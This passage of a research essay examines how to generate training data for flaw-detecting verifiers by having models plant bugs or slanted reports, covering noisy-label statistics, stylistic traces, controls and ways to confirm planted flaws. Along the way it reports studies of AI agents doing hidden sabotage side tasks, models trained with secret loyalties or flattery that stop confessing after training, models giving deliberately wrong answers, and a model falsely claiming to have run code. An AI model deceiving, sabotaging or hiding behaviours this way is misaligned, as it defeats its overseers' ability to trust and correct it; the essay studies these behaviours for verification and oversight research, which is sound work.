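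A separate comparison of injectors is more informative. Through training, the injector learned to plant bugs that the teacher could reliably repair, and its bugs became easier on average. The share that the student fixed on every attempt rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, and the teacher's share rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. Among bugs that the student fixed only some of the time, the teacher did better on 9 out of 9, compared with 6 out of 10 before training.

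One of those bugs was in React Redux, a library that keeps a web page up to date with its data. The trained injector deleted three lines that notify other parts of the page when the data change. The student fixed this bug in two of four attempts and the teacher in all four, so the bug earned the full reward. A design flaw throughout the library would have earned the same reward. Of these rewards, only Choi's similarity measure encourages realism, and none is higher for a flaw that affects more of the code.

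### Changing the task without giving up control

FeatAdd makes the agent build a real feature, so its mistakes arise while it is designing something. However, the developer can't choose the flaw. Someone who wants a verifier to recognise unsafe assumptions about time zones could run FeatAdd a thousand times and get mostly other bugs. FeatAdd may also produce fewer bugs as models improve, because an agent that adds features correctly produces none. Sonwane and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the weaker student model to write the features, as well as adapting the instructions to produce particular kinds of bug.

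A hidden instruction could plant a flaw by giving the agent a false assumption. Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop faster by storing prices, and tells it to assume that a price never changes once a customer has opened the page. The agent might save the price in the basket, skip checking it again at checkout, and calculate refunds from the saved figure. The parts would be consistent with each other, but the shop would charge the wrong amount whenever a price changed after the customer opened the page. The developer would know what to test for because they supplied the false assumption.

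A model told to "make the checkout charge the wrong price" could produce the same symptom by altering one number. The evidence suggests that models will often do this. BugInstruct asked for a distant cause and still averaged 1.3 files, and Wei's direct prompt led to one-line changes. Telling a model to plant a flaw doesn't make the flaw non-local, but changing what the model is trying to build may, because the flaw can then shape later decisions.

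The evidence for this is still indirect, because none of these studies compared the bugs an agent produces when told to build a feature on a false assumption with those it produces when simply asked for a bug. Kirchner's sneaky prover also wrote entire solutions, yet its errors became more local during training. The shop's developer would face the same problem if the agent could satisfy the instruction with a single line at checkout. To avoid this, the assumption has to affect several parts of the feature, and the agent has to build all of them.

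## Training without a clean original

If the shop's developer succeeds, the agent builds the whole price feature on the false assumption, and no version of that feature exists without the flaw. The developer has to find substitutes for the label, the flaw's location and the matching control that an edit would have supplied.

The simplest substitute for a clean original is a second set of artifacts, produced by the same generator doing the same task without the hidden instruction. The verifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. This can work even when many of the labels are wrong, but only if the sets differ in nothing except how often the work is flawed.

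### Labels that are often wrong

In the reading example, the developer could label a thousand reports "flawed" because the generator was told to leave out the pupils who quit, and label a thousand reports written without that instruction "sound". Some labels in each set will be wrong, because the instruction sometimes fails and the generator sometimes makes mistakes without it.

Let p be the landing rate, the share of instructed reports that really have the intended flaw, and suppose for now that the rest are sound. Let b be the natural defect rate, the share of uninstructed reports that are flawed anyway. The verifier flags a share t of flawed reports and a share f of sound ones. If its flags depend only on whether a report is flawed, then

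flagged share of instructed reports = p·t + (1 − p)·f

flagged share of uninstructed reports = b·t + (1 − b)·f

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (p − b)·t − (p − b)·f = (p − b)(t − f)

Suppose 70% of the instructed reports and 20% of the uninstructed ones are flawed (p = 0.7, b = 0.2), and the verifier flags 90% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones (t = 0.9, f = 0.1). Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and sound reports, is 90%. It flags 66% of the instructed reports and 26% of the uninstructed ones, a gap of 40 points, while the gap between flawed and sound reports is 80 points. If the labels count every instructed report as flawed and every uninstructed one as sound, the verifier's measured balanced accuracy is (66 + 74) / 2 = 70%, and even a perfect verifier would score only 75%.

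Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the general version of this result. Let α be the share of sound items among those labelled flawed, and β the share of flawed items among those labelled sound. Then

measured balanced error = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2

With α = 1 − p = 0.3 and β = b = 0.2, a true error of 10% gives a measured error of 0.5 × 10% + 25% = 30%, which matches the 70% accuracy above. As long as α + β is below 1, the verifier with the lowest measured error also has the lowest true error. If p equals b, the two sets contain the same mixture, so the labels carry no information.

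Menon and colleagues show that balanced error is one of the few measures for which the developer can find the best verifier without knowing anything about the error rates. Plain accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy when the two sets are equally large, so it makes sense to use as many uninstructed reports as instructed ones. The uninstructed reports are also necessary. In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that a single unlabelled set gives no unbiased estimate of a classifier's error, but that two sets with different proportions of each class do.

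Because of the wrong labels, the developer in the example still needs about nine times as many reports to estimate the verifier's true accuracy with the same precision, even if p and b are known exactly. The wrong labels also distort the verifier's confidence. If the two sets are the same size, a report that is certainly flawed comes from the instructed set with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, so a verifier that learned these labels perfectly would never be more than 78% sure of a flaw.

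The developer can't determine p and b from the labels alone. A measured score of 70% could come from a verifier with 90% accuracy when p − b is 0.5, or from a perfect one when p − b is 0.4. To recover the true gap, the developer has to check the artifacts separately to find p − b, then divide the measured gap by it. That check should count natural flaws in the instructed reports as well as planted ones. If the reports in which the instruction failed have natural flaws as often as any others, 76% of the instructed set is flawed, and the verifier with 90% accuracy has a measured score of 72% instead of 70%.

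An experiment on chatbots fits the formula. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024), Zhang, Gangal and colleagues trained a small model to detect hallucinations, which are claims that a chatbot's source material contradicts or doesn't support. GPT-4 rewrote each chatbot response twice, once to make it faithful to the source and once to add a hallucination. When the researchers checked 100 responses and their rewrites by hand, they found hallucinations in 59% of the originals, 49% of the "faithful" rewrites and 95% of the hallucinated ones.

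They trained the detector on different pairs of these sets and tested it on chatbot responses that people had labelled. F1 measures combined success on both classes, with a maximum of 1.

| Set labelled flawed | Set labelled sound | Difference in flawed share | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated rewrites | Faithful rewrites | 46 points | 0.762 |
| Hallucinated rewrites | Original responses | 36 points | 0.683 |
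| Original responses | Faithful rewrites | 10 points | 0.509 |

The detector did better the more the two sets differed, as the formula suggests. But the first pair is also the only one in which GPT-4 wrote both sets as rewrites. In the other two, the detector could learn to recognise rewriting, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of the wrong labels.

### A perfect score for recognising the instruction

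The derivation assumes that the verifier responds only to flaws. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) states the same assumption in statistical terms. Flawed items in one set must look like flawed items in the other, and the same must hold for sound items. The assumption fails if the hidden instruction leaves a recognisable trace in the style of the reports, because sound reports from the instructed set then no longer look like sound reports from the other set.

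The table shows how four verifiers would score with p = 0.7 and b = 0.2. The last column gives their true balanced accuracy on ordinary work, written without any hidden instruction.

| What the verifier flags | Instructed work flagged | Uninstructed work flagged | Measured accuracy | On ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 | 66% | 26% | 70% | 90% |
| Every flaw and nothing else | 70% | 20% | 75% | 100% |
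| Every planted flaw but no natural ones | 70% | 0% | 85% | 50% |
| Traces of the instruction | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A verifier that flags a report only when it finds traces of planting gets a perfect score in training, but ordinary work has no such traces, so it misses every flaw there. It also outscores a verifier that never makes a mistake, which loses points for catching natural flaws in reports labelled "sound".

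The table also suggests a warning sign, which no published experiment has tested. If p and b are known, a score well above 75% can't come from judging flaws alone. A score above 85% can't come from finding the planted flaws alone either, so the verifier must be using something else.

Language models leave such traces when they write to an instruction. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had models write one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false sentence for each of many photo captions. They then trained a classifier to sort the sentences without seeing the captions. Nobody can tell whether "Two women are swimming in a pool" is false without knowing what the photo shows, so a classifier that found no traces would be right about a third of the time. Theirs was right 86% to 96% of the time on the models' sentences, and 72% of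 the time on sentences that people had written to the same instructions.

The words GPT-4 repeated helped reveal which of its sentences were supposed to be false. It used "swimming" in more than 16,000 sentences, 92% of which were supposed to be false. For each of the three models, ten such words were enough to sort more than 60% of the sentences correctly as true or false. Some of the words came from examples in the prompt, so a developer who shows the generator one example of a flawed report may find pieces of it in every report it generates.

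Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's examples and agreed with 94% of the labels. A high landing rate therefore doesn't protect against style cues. Using several generators may not help much either, because classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on sentences written by people.

Length is another likely cue. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that, in 15,443 pairs of answers to the same financial questions, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. Models' natural mistakes tend to be long too, so this difference isn't always a trace of planting. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), length detected natural mistakes nearly as well as some much more elaborate methods. So a verifier that relies on length could do somewhat better than chance on ordinary work without checking anything.

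### More text leaves more room for traces

An edit can leave traces only in the words it changes. A hidden instruction can affect every heading, comparison and sentence the generator writes, and faint traces add up over a long report. Suppose a certain phrasing habit appears in 55% of instructed sentences and 45% of uninstructed ones. From one sentence, a verifier can guess the origin correctly 55% of the time. If the sentences are independent, counting the habit over 100 of them raises this to about 84%, and over 400 to about 98%.

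*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from another problem. It studied whether a company can tell from a chatbot's answers that someone has copied its system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. Over 288,000 answers, the choice of prompt explained about 24% of the variation in similarity between answers. The figure was only 1.7% for a set of general-knowledge questions with standard answers, but 43% for mathematics problems solved step by step. Some of the prompts set quite different tasks, so a hidden instruction that leaves the task unchanged would probably have a smaller effect.

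A hidden instruction can leave a trace that is visible only across many artifacts. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) presents a method that reconstructs hidden prompts from many ordinary answers. A verifier in training also sees many artifacts made from the same few instructions, so it could learn to detect such a trace.

Edits can leave their own traces, such as an editor's preference for a few types of error. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that detectors trained on bugs inserted into correct programs scored above 90% in tests, but that fewer than 10% of their alarms in real software were right. The paper attributes this gap to the mismatch between inserted and real bugs. The rarity of real bugs may also contribute. If one program in a hundred has a bug, a detector that flags 90% of buggy programs (t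 = 0.9) and 10% of correct ones (f = 0.1) is right in only 8% of its alarms, even without any mismatch.

### Removing the traces

The developer can ask the generator to write flawed work in the style of sound work. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had a model summarise the length, tone and wording of sound chatbot responses as a list of guidelines, then added the list to the prompt for writing hallucinated responses. Detectors trained on these responses gained 0.007 to 0.010 in F1 on hallucinations in the matched style.

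On unfamiliar tasks, the average score was 0.867 with the guidelines and 0.824 without them. But on text from unfamiliar generators, the detectors scored slightly lower with the guidelines (0.846) than without them (0.867). All of these tests used planted hallucinations, so they don't show whether the guidelines help a detector find natural ones.

Another option is to pass both sets through the same rewriting step, as *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) does to put correct and incorrect mathematics solutions into a standard format. The rewriting model has to preserve the reasoning, including the errors. It could repair the flaw in a long report or add a new one, so the developer would have to check the flaw again.

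Varying the instruction should help too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested how well probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detect deception. The wording of the instruction used to produce the training examples explained about 71% of the differences in the probes' performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. A verifier reads text rather than internal activity, but it could also overfit to one wording.

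The experiment with photo captions suggests a test for remaining traces. The developer could remove the enrolment figures and the data appendix from every reading report, then train a small model to separate the instructed reports from the rest. Without the data, the model can't detect that forty pupils are missing, so a high score would mean it was using some other cue. That cue might be the conclusion. If only flawed reports conclude that the programme worked, a verifier can score well by flagging every report with that conclusion.

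### Marking a critique without a marked passage

Unlike an edit, a hidden instruction gives the developer the cause of the flaw but not the passages it affected.

One way around this is to ask for a verdict alone, but such training can reward bad reasoning. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that a garbled critique of a proof still earned the reward if its verdict happened to be right. The remedy was a second model that penalised repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions, without judging the mathematics. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) prints a critique that labels a student's answer incorrect but then describes the student's logic as consistent with a known result, so a reader who acted on it would leave the error in place.

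The alternative is to mark the critique against the instruction and its effects. For the reading report, the reference description would name the forty missing pupils as the cause and list five effects: the sample of sixty, the average gain of 8 points, the 3-point advantage, the favourable summary and the recommendation for more funding.

No source compares ways to mark a critique that names only one of these effects, so the choice is a matter of judgement. "The recommendation for more funding is not justified" is true, but a reader could say it of almost any report. Giving a point for each effect would be worse, because a critique that doubts the average, the advantage, the summary and the recommendation would earn four points out of five without mentioning the missing pupils, while one that mentioned only the missing pupils might earn a single point.

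It seems better to give most of the credit for identifying the cause, and some credit for identifying an effect only when the critique explains what is wrong with it. A practical test is whether the correction the critique calls for would remove the flaw, similar to the extra reward in *Hide and Seek with LLMs*. Deleting the recommendation would leave the false advantage in place, whereas counting all hundred pupils would change every figure that depends on the sample.

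The verifier should not have to guess the hidden instruction. "The writer wanted to please the programme's sponsors" may be correct, but nothing in the report supports it, and rewarding such guesses would teach the verifier to accuse writers of bad motives. The verifier could also learn to write "the report may leave out pupils who quit" about every school programme. The developer can penalise that complaint when the verifier makes it falsely about a sound report. The developer can also compare each critique with the reference descriptions of other reports, and withhold credit if it matches many of them, because it is then too general.

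After a generator writes a slanted report, somebody has to identify the effects of the slant. Recchia and colleagues had experts do this for some flaws in their collection that models had introduced on request. The experts reviewed the flaws, sometimes rewrote them, and described what was wrong. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to catch AI agents at sabotage, a model does a simpler version of this job by marking the first step at which an agent works on its hidden side task. That is useful for a record of actions, but the first sign of a slant in a report may be a harmless-looking choice of dates.

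### Uninstructed runs

*Telling FIBS* uses uninstructed runs, in which the agents receive the main task without the side task, as its control. These runs match the flawed work in topic, difficulty and generator, and each control requires only one more run. Unlike a clean original, they don't match the flawed work sentence by sentence, so two reports on the same programme may differ in structure and emphasis for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

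Their other weakness is the natural defect rate, b. Since only p − b matters in the formula, reducing b from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the measured score of the 90% verifier from 70% to 74%, just as raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 would. The developer can reduce b by discarding uninstructed reports that fail a check, but reports with subtle flaws may pass and would still be labeled "sound".

### A harmless instruction for the control

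Unlike instructed runs, uninstructed runs lack the flaw and give the generator no extra instruction to follow. To separate the effects of these two differences, the developer can give the control runs a placebo, a harmless hidden instruction of similar length and form, such as one to describe the school's timetable in detail.

Researchers already use placebos in other prompt experiments. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tests whether feedback about failed tests helps a model repair code, and gives some runs generic advice with the same number of bullet points as the feedback. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a list of French and English word pairs raised a small model's scores on English tasks by 2.33 points, but a list of unrelated statements raised them by 2.60. The gain therefore did not depend on the translations.

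The same comparison could expose a bad verifier. Suppose a verifier flags 26% of reports written without a hidden instruction but 50% of reports written with a harmless one. If both sets have the same natural defect rate, the extra 24 points come from some trace of being instructed. No source has made this comparison with planted flaws.

A harmless instruction may still affect the work. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found that telling models that a simulated user had no preference changed their choices for that user. An instruction to dwell on the timetable might lead the model to leave out a paragraph on method, so the developer has to check the control reports for new flaws. A harmless instruction also can't reproduce every trace of one that plants a flaw, because an order to favour a programme affects the tone in ways that an order about timetables doesn't.

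A closer match would use the same instruction on data that make it harmless. The developer could tell the generator that pupils who leave don't count, and give it the records of a programme that nobody left. If the instruction is a secret aim to promote a programme, the developer could choose one that really did raise scores. The flawed and clean sets would then share the same promotional tone, so the verifier would have to compare the claims with the data. This too is untested. It requires suitable data, and the generator may exaggerate even a good case.

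Reports in which the instruction failed can also serve as controls. At a landing rate of 0.7, three in ten instructed reports lack the intended flaw, and the developer can relabel them as sound after confirming that they have no other flaws. However, if the instruction failed because the generator largely ignored it, these reports may carry weaker traces of the instruction than the flawed ones do.

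### Repaired twins

The closest substitute for a clean original is a repaired twin, which the developer makes by correcting the flawed artifact. It keeps the topic, structure and most of the wording. Comparing the two versions shows which passages the correction changed, so a repaired twin can supply both the missing control and the flaw's location.

A repair, like an edit that plants a false premise, has to reach every affected passage. If it misses one, the report contradicts itself but is still labeled "sound". The only figures on repair come from the short chatbot responses that Zhang and colleagues checked. When GPT-4 tried to make those responses faithful, it corrected 11 of the 59 flawed ones and spoiled 1 of the 41 sound ones. GPT-4 was not told what was wrong with each response, or whether anything was. A developer who can name the planted flaw should do better, though a long report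 would be harder to correct.

Repair also reverses the usual editing cue, because the sound version now contains the altered passages. A verifier could learn that patched text is safe. The developer could counter this by having the same editor reword comparable passages in the flawed version without correcting them. If a flaw affects most of the report, it may be easier to give the generator its flawed report along with the true assumption and have it rewrite the whole report. The new version would be more consistent than a patched one but would match the flawed report less closely, and someone would still have to confirm that the flaw was gone.

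## Checking that the intended flaw is present

Before repairing a flawed report or training a verifier on it, a developer has to confirm that the report contains the intended flaw, because the generator may not have followed the hidden instruction.

### Five ways an instruction fails to land

Suppose the developer again tells a generator to assume that pupils who leave the reading programme don't count. The last column of the table shows what goes wrong if the developer labels the result "flawed" without checking it.

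| Failure | What the generator returns | What the verifier learns from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message declining to write a misleading report | To flag refusals |
| Giveaway remark | A report on sixty pupils that omits the others "as requested" | To look for the remark |
| Correct work anyway | A report on all hundred pupils, with a gain of 4.8 | To object to sound work |
| Flaw without effect | A report on sixty pupils whose results match those of all hundred | To object to a correct conclusion |
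| Different flaw | A report on all hundred pupils with an error in the comparison group | To complain about missing pupils and overlook the real error |

Refusals cause the least trouble, because they are easy to recognise and the developer can try another generator. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, one without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, to generate thousands of conversations in which a model flatters users, invents citations or otherwise misbehaves.

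Some giveaway remarks, such as "as requested", reveal the instruction, and the developer can delete them. Others reveal the flaw itself, such as a warning that the forty people who left may have gained less, and a reader who takes that warning seriously isn't misled. If the developer deletes the warning, the report is misleading again, although its summary may still be more cautious than the developer wanted. For *Knowingly Wrong*, GPT-4o sorted trivia answers using categories that covered refusals, hints and correct answers, but not the last two failures in the table.

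Models vary widely in how often they do correct work when told to include flaws. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on requests that go against their training. One type asks simple questions, such as which planet is the largest, and tells the model to get only a certain number right, for example five out of ten. Another asks for an answer with a set number of typing errors in each sentence. On the English versions, scores ranged from 0 to 93.9 for wrong answers and from 14.0 to 88.4 for flawed text. The table gives some of these scores.

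| Model | Wrong answers on request | Flawed text on request |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 79.1 |
| Claude 4 Opus (with reasoning) | 90.3 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (with reasoning) | 58.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 21.9 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

Models that reasoned before answering usually did better. Language also mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0 for wrong answers in English but 26.2 on the same requests in Chinese. A low score doesn't always mean that a model wouldn't give wrong answers, because getting six answers right instead of five also counts as a failure. These were short, open requests to 2025 models, so the scores can't predict how often a current model will slant a whole report. But they do show that developers have to measure how often the generator they use produces the intended flaw.

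### When the flaw makes no difference

A generator can follow the instruction exactly and still produce no flaw that matters. For example, excluding the people who left doesn't change the average gain if they gained 8 points like everyone else.

There are also intermediate cases. If the leavers had gained 7 points, the full average would be (60 × 8 + 40 × 7) / 100 = 7.6, and leaving them out would exaggerate the programme's lead over the comparison group from 2.6 points to 3. The full average falls below the comparison group's 5 only if the leavers gained less than half a point. The developer therefore has to decide how large an effect counts as a flaw. Reports in which the omission has no effect are best left out of the training data, because a critique that objects to the missing pupils would still be right about the method.

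Software testers have had the same problem for decades. In mutation testing, a program makes many small changes to some code and runs the project's tests on each changed version, called a mutant. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it. Mutants that survive can point to gaps in the tests, but some survive because the change has no effect. For example, if a counter starts at 0 and goes up by one, a loop that stops when the counter is 10 or more does the same thing as a loop that stops when it equals 10. No test can kill these equivalent mutants. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates that they make up 4% to 39% of mutants in real software.

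No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes how Meta avoids this problem when it plants a flaw in a program to create a "mutant". Engineers review only tests that pass on the original program and fail on the mutant, which shows that the two behave differently. A model screens out mutants that probably behave like the original beforehand, but only to save computing time.

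Relying on a model's opinion alone would be risky. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025), models wrote tests for mutants and could mark a mutant as equivalent to the original program. Tests later killed 599 of the marked mutants, and 742 survived. So at least 44% of the marks were wrong, and some of the survivors may be killable too.

### Known answers and tests

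The easiest check compares the artifact with something the developer already knows, such as the right answer, the pupils' records or the results of software tests. Kirchner's indicator q works this way, and *Knowingly Wrong* screens its mathematics answers the same way.

A check on the final answer shows that the artifact is wrong but not why. The "correct-then-fudge" answers that Ikram and colleagues found would pass this check, although they don't contain the kind of mistake specified in the prompt.

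The developer can better check whether the intended flaw caused the error by predicting the exact wrong result. Leaving out the people who left should give a sample of sixty and a gain of 8. If the report gives a gain of 6.2, it is also wrong, but for some other reason, so the reference description of its flaw would be false.

A second model can read the report without the instruction and guess which assumption led to the figures, and the developer can compare the guess with the real one. Models can learn to make such guesses. Training data that Ross and Andreas built made them better at inferring the misconception behind a wrong answer. A match isn't proof, because different assumptions can lead to the same figure. A secret aim is harder to check because it doesn't lead to any particular figure.

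### A demonstration that runs

For software, the developer can require an input and a small test program that together trigger the bug and cause a crash or a failed test. *WitnessGym* calls this an executable witness and requires one for every planted bug.

They worked with six Java projects that already had tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a type of bug, such as a total that skips some items, and a list of the functions that one test runs. It then planted the bug in that part of the code. Each candidate had to pass three checks:

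1. The change affects the working code, and not just its formatting, the tests or the build files.
2. A simple program finds that the change fits the requested type of bug.
3. The test passes on the original project and fails on the altered one because of the intended bug.

About 63% of the candidates passed. The 1,300 finished cases cost about $16,500, or nearly $13 each, including failed attempts and later rewriting of the code around the bugs.

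The hardest part is showing that the failure comes from the intended bug. A test can also fail because the project no longer compiles, and the researchers discarded such cases. They describe the second check as a lightweight filter for obvious mismatches, so subtler mismatches could get through.

The third check needs a clean original, which the developer of the online shop doesn't have. They can test the checkout with two orders instead. In the first, the price stays at 10, and in the second, it rises from 10 to 12 after the customer opens the page. If the shop charges 10 both times, the first order rules out a general fault in the payment system, and the second exposes the false assumption. For the reading report, the equivalent is to put the forty leavers back into the generator's own analysis and see whether 8 becomes 4.8.

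A flaw may be present even if nobody manages to demonstrate it. The researchers hid the witnesses for 900 of their cases, told six coding agents the type and location of each bug, and gave them up to three attempts to demonstrate it. Every case contained a bug that a test could expose, but the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases and the weakest in 18.2%. For one type of bug, Codex's success rate fell from 80% when the original test ran at most 40 functions to 52% when it ran more than 120. A developer who counted only the bugs Codex could demonstrate would miss nearly a third of the real ones, and probably more of those that depend on a long chain of code.

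### A judge who knows the instruction

Most reports and plans can't be run to test for the flaw, so the developer can show the artifact and the hidden instruction to a judge, usually another model, and ask whether the flaw is there. This judge has an easier job than the verifier because the instruction specifies what to look for, such as forty missing pupils. The judge needs an exact description of what counts as the flaw. To measure the judge's mistakes, the developer also needs some artifacts that people have already assessed.

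Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) include several such descriptions in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash score responses from 0 to 100 for a behaviour described in the prompt. For a model with a secret loyalty to Russia, they told the judge to consider the direction of the conclusion and ignore which topics came up. A balanced answer with a neutral conclusion scored 0. Without this rule, the judge might have treated any mention of Russia's security concerns as a slant.

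The first judge for *Inverse IFEval* matched scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. Choosing the most accurate model for each type of request and adding scoring rules and examples to the judge's instructions raised this to 98%. Suppose 100 reports are generated with an instruction to include a flaw, 60 of them have it, and the judge is equally accurate on reports with and without it. At 88% accuracy, the judge would confirm the flaw correctly in about 53 reports and wrongly in about 5, so about 8% of the confirmed reports would enter the training data with a wrong label. At 98%, only about 1% would.

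Showing the judge the instruction can also bias it. A judge told to look for missing pupils may treat the sentence "sixty pupils completed the programme" as confirmation, even if the report counts all hundred. The developer can measure this bias by giving the judge reports written without the instruction, along with the same description of the flaw, and having people check any flaws it finds. Having the judge identify the relevant passages and recalculate the result also helps, because a person or program can then check its reasoning.

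### The generator's own report

The developer can also ask the generator what it did. This takes very little effort, and the generator may identify choices that an outside reader would think were accidental, such as the years it used for a comparison. It can also report that the task was impossible. Ikram and colleagues let their model mark a wrong answer as unreachable if no plausible single mistake led to it. A developer could offer a similar option for cases where the data make the intended flaw impossible.

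These answers aren't reliable enough to use as labels. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways of detecting when Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, has lied, cheated or changed its judgement to please a user. It scores them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Who answers the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model itself, in a follow-up question | 0.776 |
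| Another, more capable model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| An observer that shares the model's weights | 0.907 |

In one example, the model falsely claimed to have run code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer is a separate role within the same model, trained only to describe the model's behaviour accurately. Part of this training resembles detecting a hidden instruction. The researchers told the model to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the response without seeing the instruction. Two larger models trained on the same data scored below 0.7, which suggests that sharing weights with the model helps the observer.

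The tests mostly concern behaviour that nobody had openly requested. A generator may describe requested flaws more honestly, but its training could change this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with hidden behaviours often readily confessed to them when asked, but did so far less often after further training not to confess. Rewarding a generator for flaws that a verifier misses might have a similar effect, although neither study tested this. It is safest to use the generator's report as a list of passages for another check to examine.

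### An instruction that works on average

Comparing instructed runs with uninstructed ones shows whether the instruction makes the flaw more common. The developer needs many artifacts from each group and has to apply the same check to all of them.

Kane and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to models from *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours came from training, on either example conversations or documents that described them, and not from a prompt. The results therefore don't show how often hidden instructions land, but a developer can borrow the rule. Kane and colleagues needed models that clearly showed their behaviour, so that they could test a new detection method. They set two conditions in advance:

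- On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, the model shows it more than 50% of the time.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between this model and the ordinary Qwen3-14B is more than 20 percentage points.

The first condition requires the behaviour to be common. The second requires it to be much more common than in a model without the special training, since ordinary models sometimes flatter users too. Only 7 of the 13 models met both. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that all their main models, built on a larger Llama model, showed their intended behaviours more strongly than Llama without the special training. That is a weaker requirement, so the two results don't conflict.

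Suppose a developer finds the missing-pupils flaw in 12 of 20 instructed reports and 2 of 20 uninstructed ones. The rates are 60% and 10%, a difference of 50 points. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.13

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 25 to 75 points. The instruction passes because 60% is above 50% and the interval's lower end, 25 points, is above 20.

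The instruction only just passes, though. With 11 flawed reports in the first group and 3 in the second, the interval would run from about 13 to 67 points and the instruction would fail. Twenty reports of each kind are enough to detect a useless instruction, but they give only a rough estimate of the landing rate. With 100 of each and the original rates, the interval would narrow to between 39 and 61 points.

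Although the instruction passed, 8 of the 20 reports lack the flaw. If the developer labels all 20 "flawed", those 8 will weaken the signal from the labels, as the formula for mixed sets predicts. The developer has to check each report to label it correctly. SPC's paired continuations do this for a single step of reasoning, but they require the original step.

The average rate at which an instruction produces its intended flaw is still useful, because it shows how far to trust a judge's verdict on one report. If the rate is 60%, about 92% of the flaws confirmed by the judge with 88% accuracy are real. If the rate is only 10%, the same judge confirms about 9 real flaws and 11 false ones in every 100 reports, so more than half of its confirmations are wrong. The developer should therefore try each instruction on a small batch, drop those that rarely produce the flaw, and check individual artifacts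 only for the rest.

A check on one report doesn't show that the instruction caused the flaw. Since 2 of the 20 uninstructed reports had it too, about 2 of the 12 instructed ones might have had it anyway. The cause doesn't matter for training, because the reference description is true either way.

### Why train a verifier if a check can confirm the flaw?

A script can confirm that pupils are missing only because the developer knows to look for that flaw. The same script would pass a report that counts all hundred pupils but compares them with an unusually weak group. A judge given the hidden instruction is also told what to look for. Ordinary reports have no hidden instruction to give the judge or turn into a script, so it is still useful to train a verifier to find flaws from just the report and the task.

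The objection is right about errors that recur in the same form. If every school sends its records with its report, a script that recalculates the average for all enrolled pupils will be cheaper and more reliable than a trained verifier. The verifier is worth training for errors that nobody has thought to write a script for, which requires its skill to carry over from the planted flaws to different ones.

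### What the check leaves out

A developer who discards every unconfirmed artifact keeps only flaws that the check can detect. Bugs in *WitnessGym* must cause a visible failure, which excludes changes that only make a program slower. In the audit by Kane and colleagues, two of the six models that failed had behaviours described as subtle, and none of the seven that passed did. One of the two favoured Russian interests in policy analysis, and the other promoted itself. The audit result alone doesn't show whether these two models rarely displayed their behaviour or displayed it too faintly for the judge to notice.

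Removing unclear cases suited Kane and colleagues, but a developer who wants a verifier to catch slanted reports may lose the best examples by doing the same. If an instruction produces 50 obvious slants and 50 subtle ones, and the judge confirms 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, the training data will contain 45 obvious slants and 15 subtle ones. The subtle share falls from a half to a quarter.

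The best remedy is to run the check with more information than the verifier has, such as the pupils' records. The check can then confirm a flaw easily even when the verifier would find it hard to spot.

Using several checks also helps, because a judge may catch an omission that a script misses. But if the developer counts a flaw as present when any one check confirms it, each added check can add false confirmations. Two judges that each wrongly confirm the flaw in 12% of reports without it would together wrongly confirm it in about 23% of them if their mistakes were independent.

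The developer should set the unconfirmed reports aside rather than relabel them as sound, because some contain flaws that the check missed, and the verifier would learn to approve them. Experts should read a sample of these reports to estimate how many real flaws the check is missing. If even experts who have the instruction and the data can't confirm a flaw, the developer has to use proxy failures instead.

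## Whether verifiers trained on planted flaws find real ones

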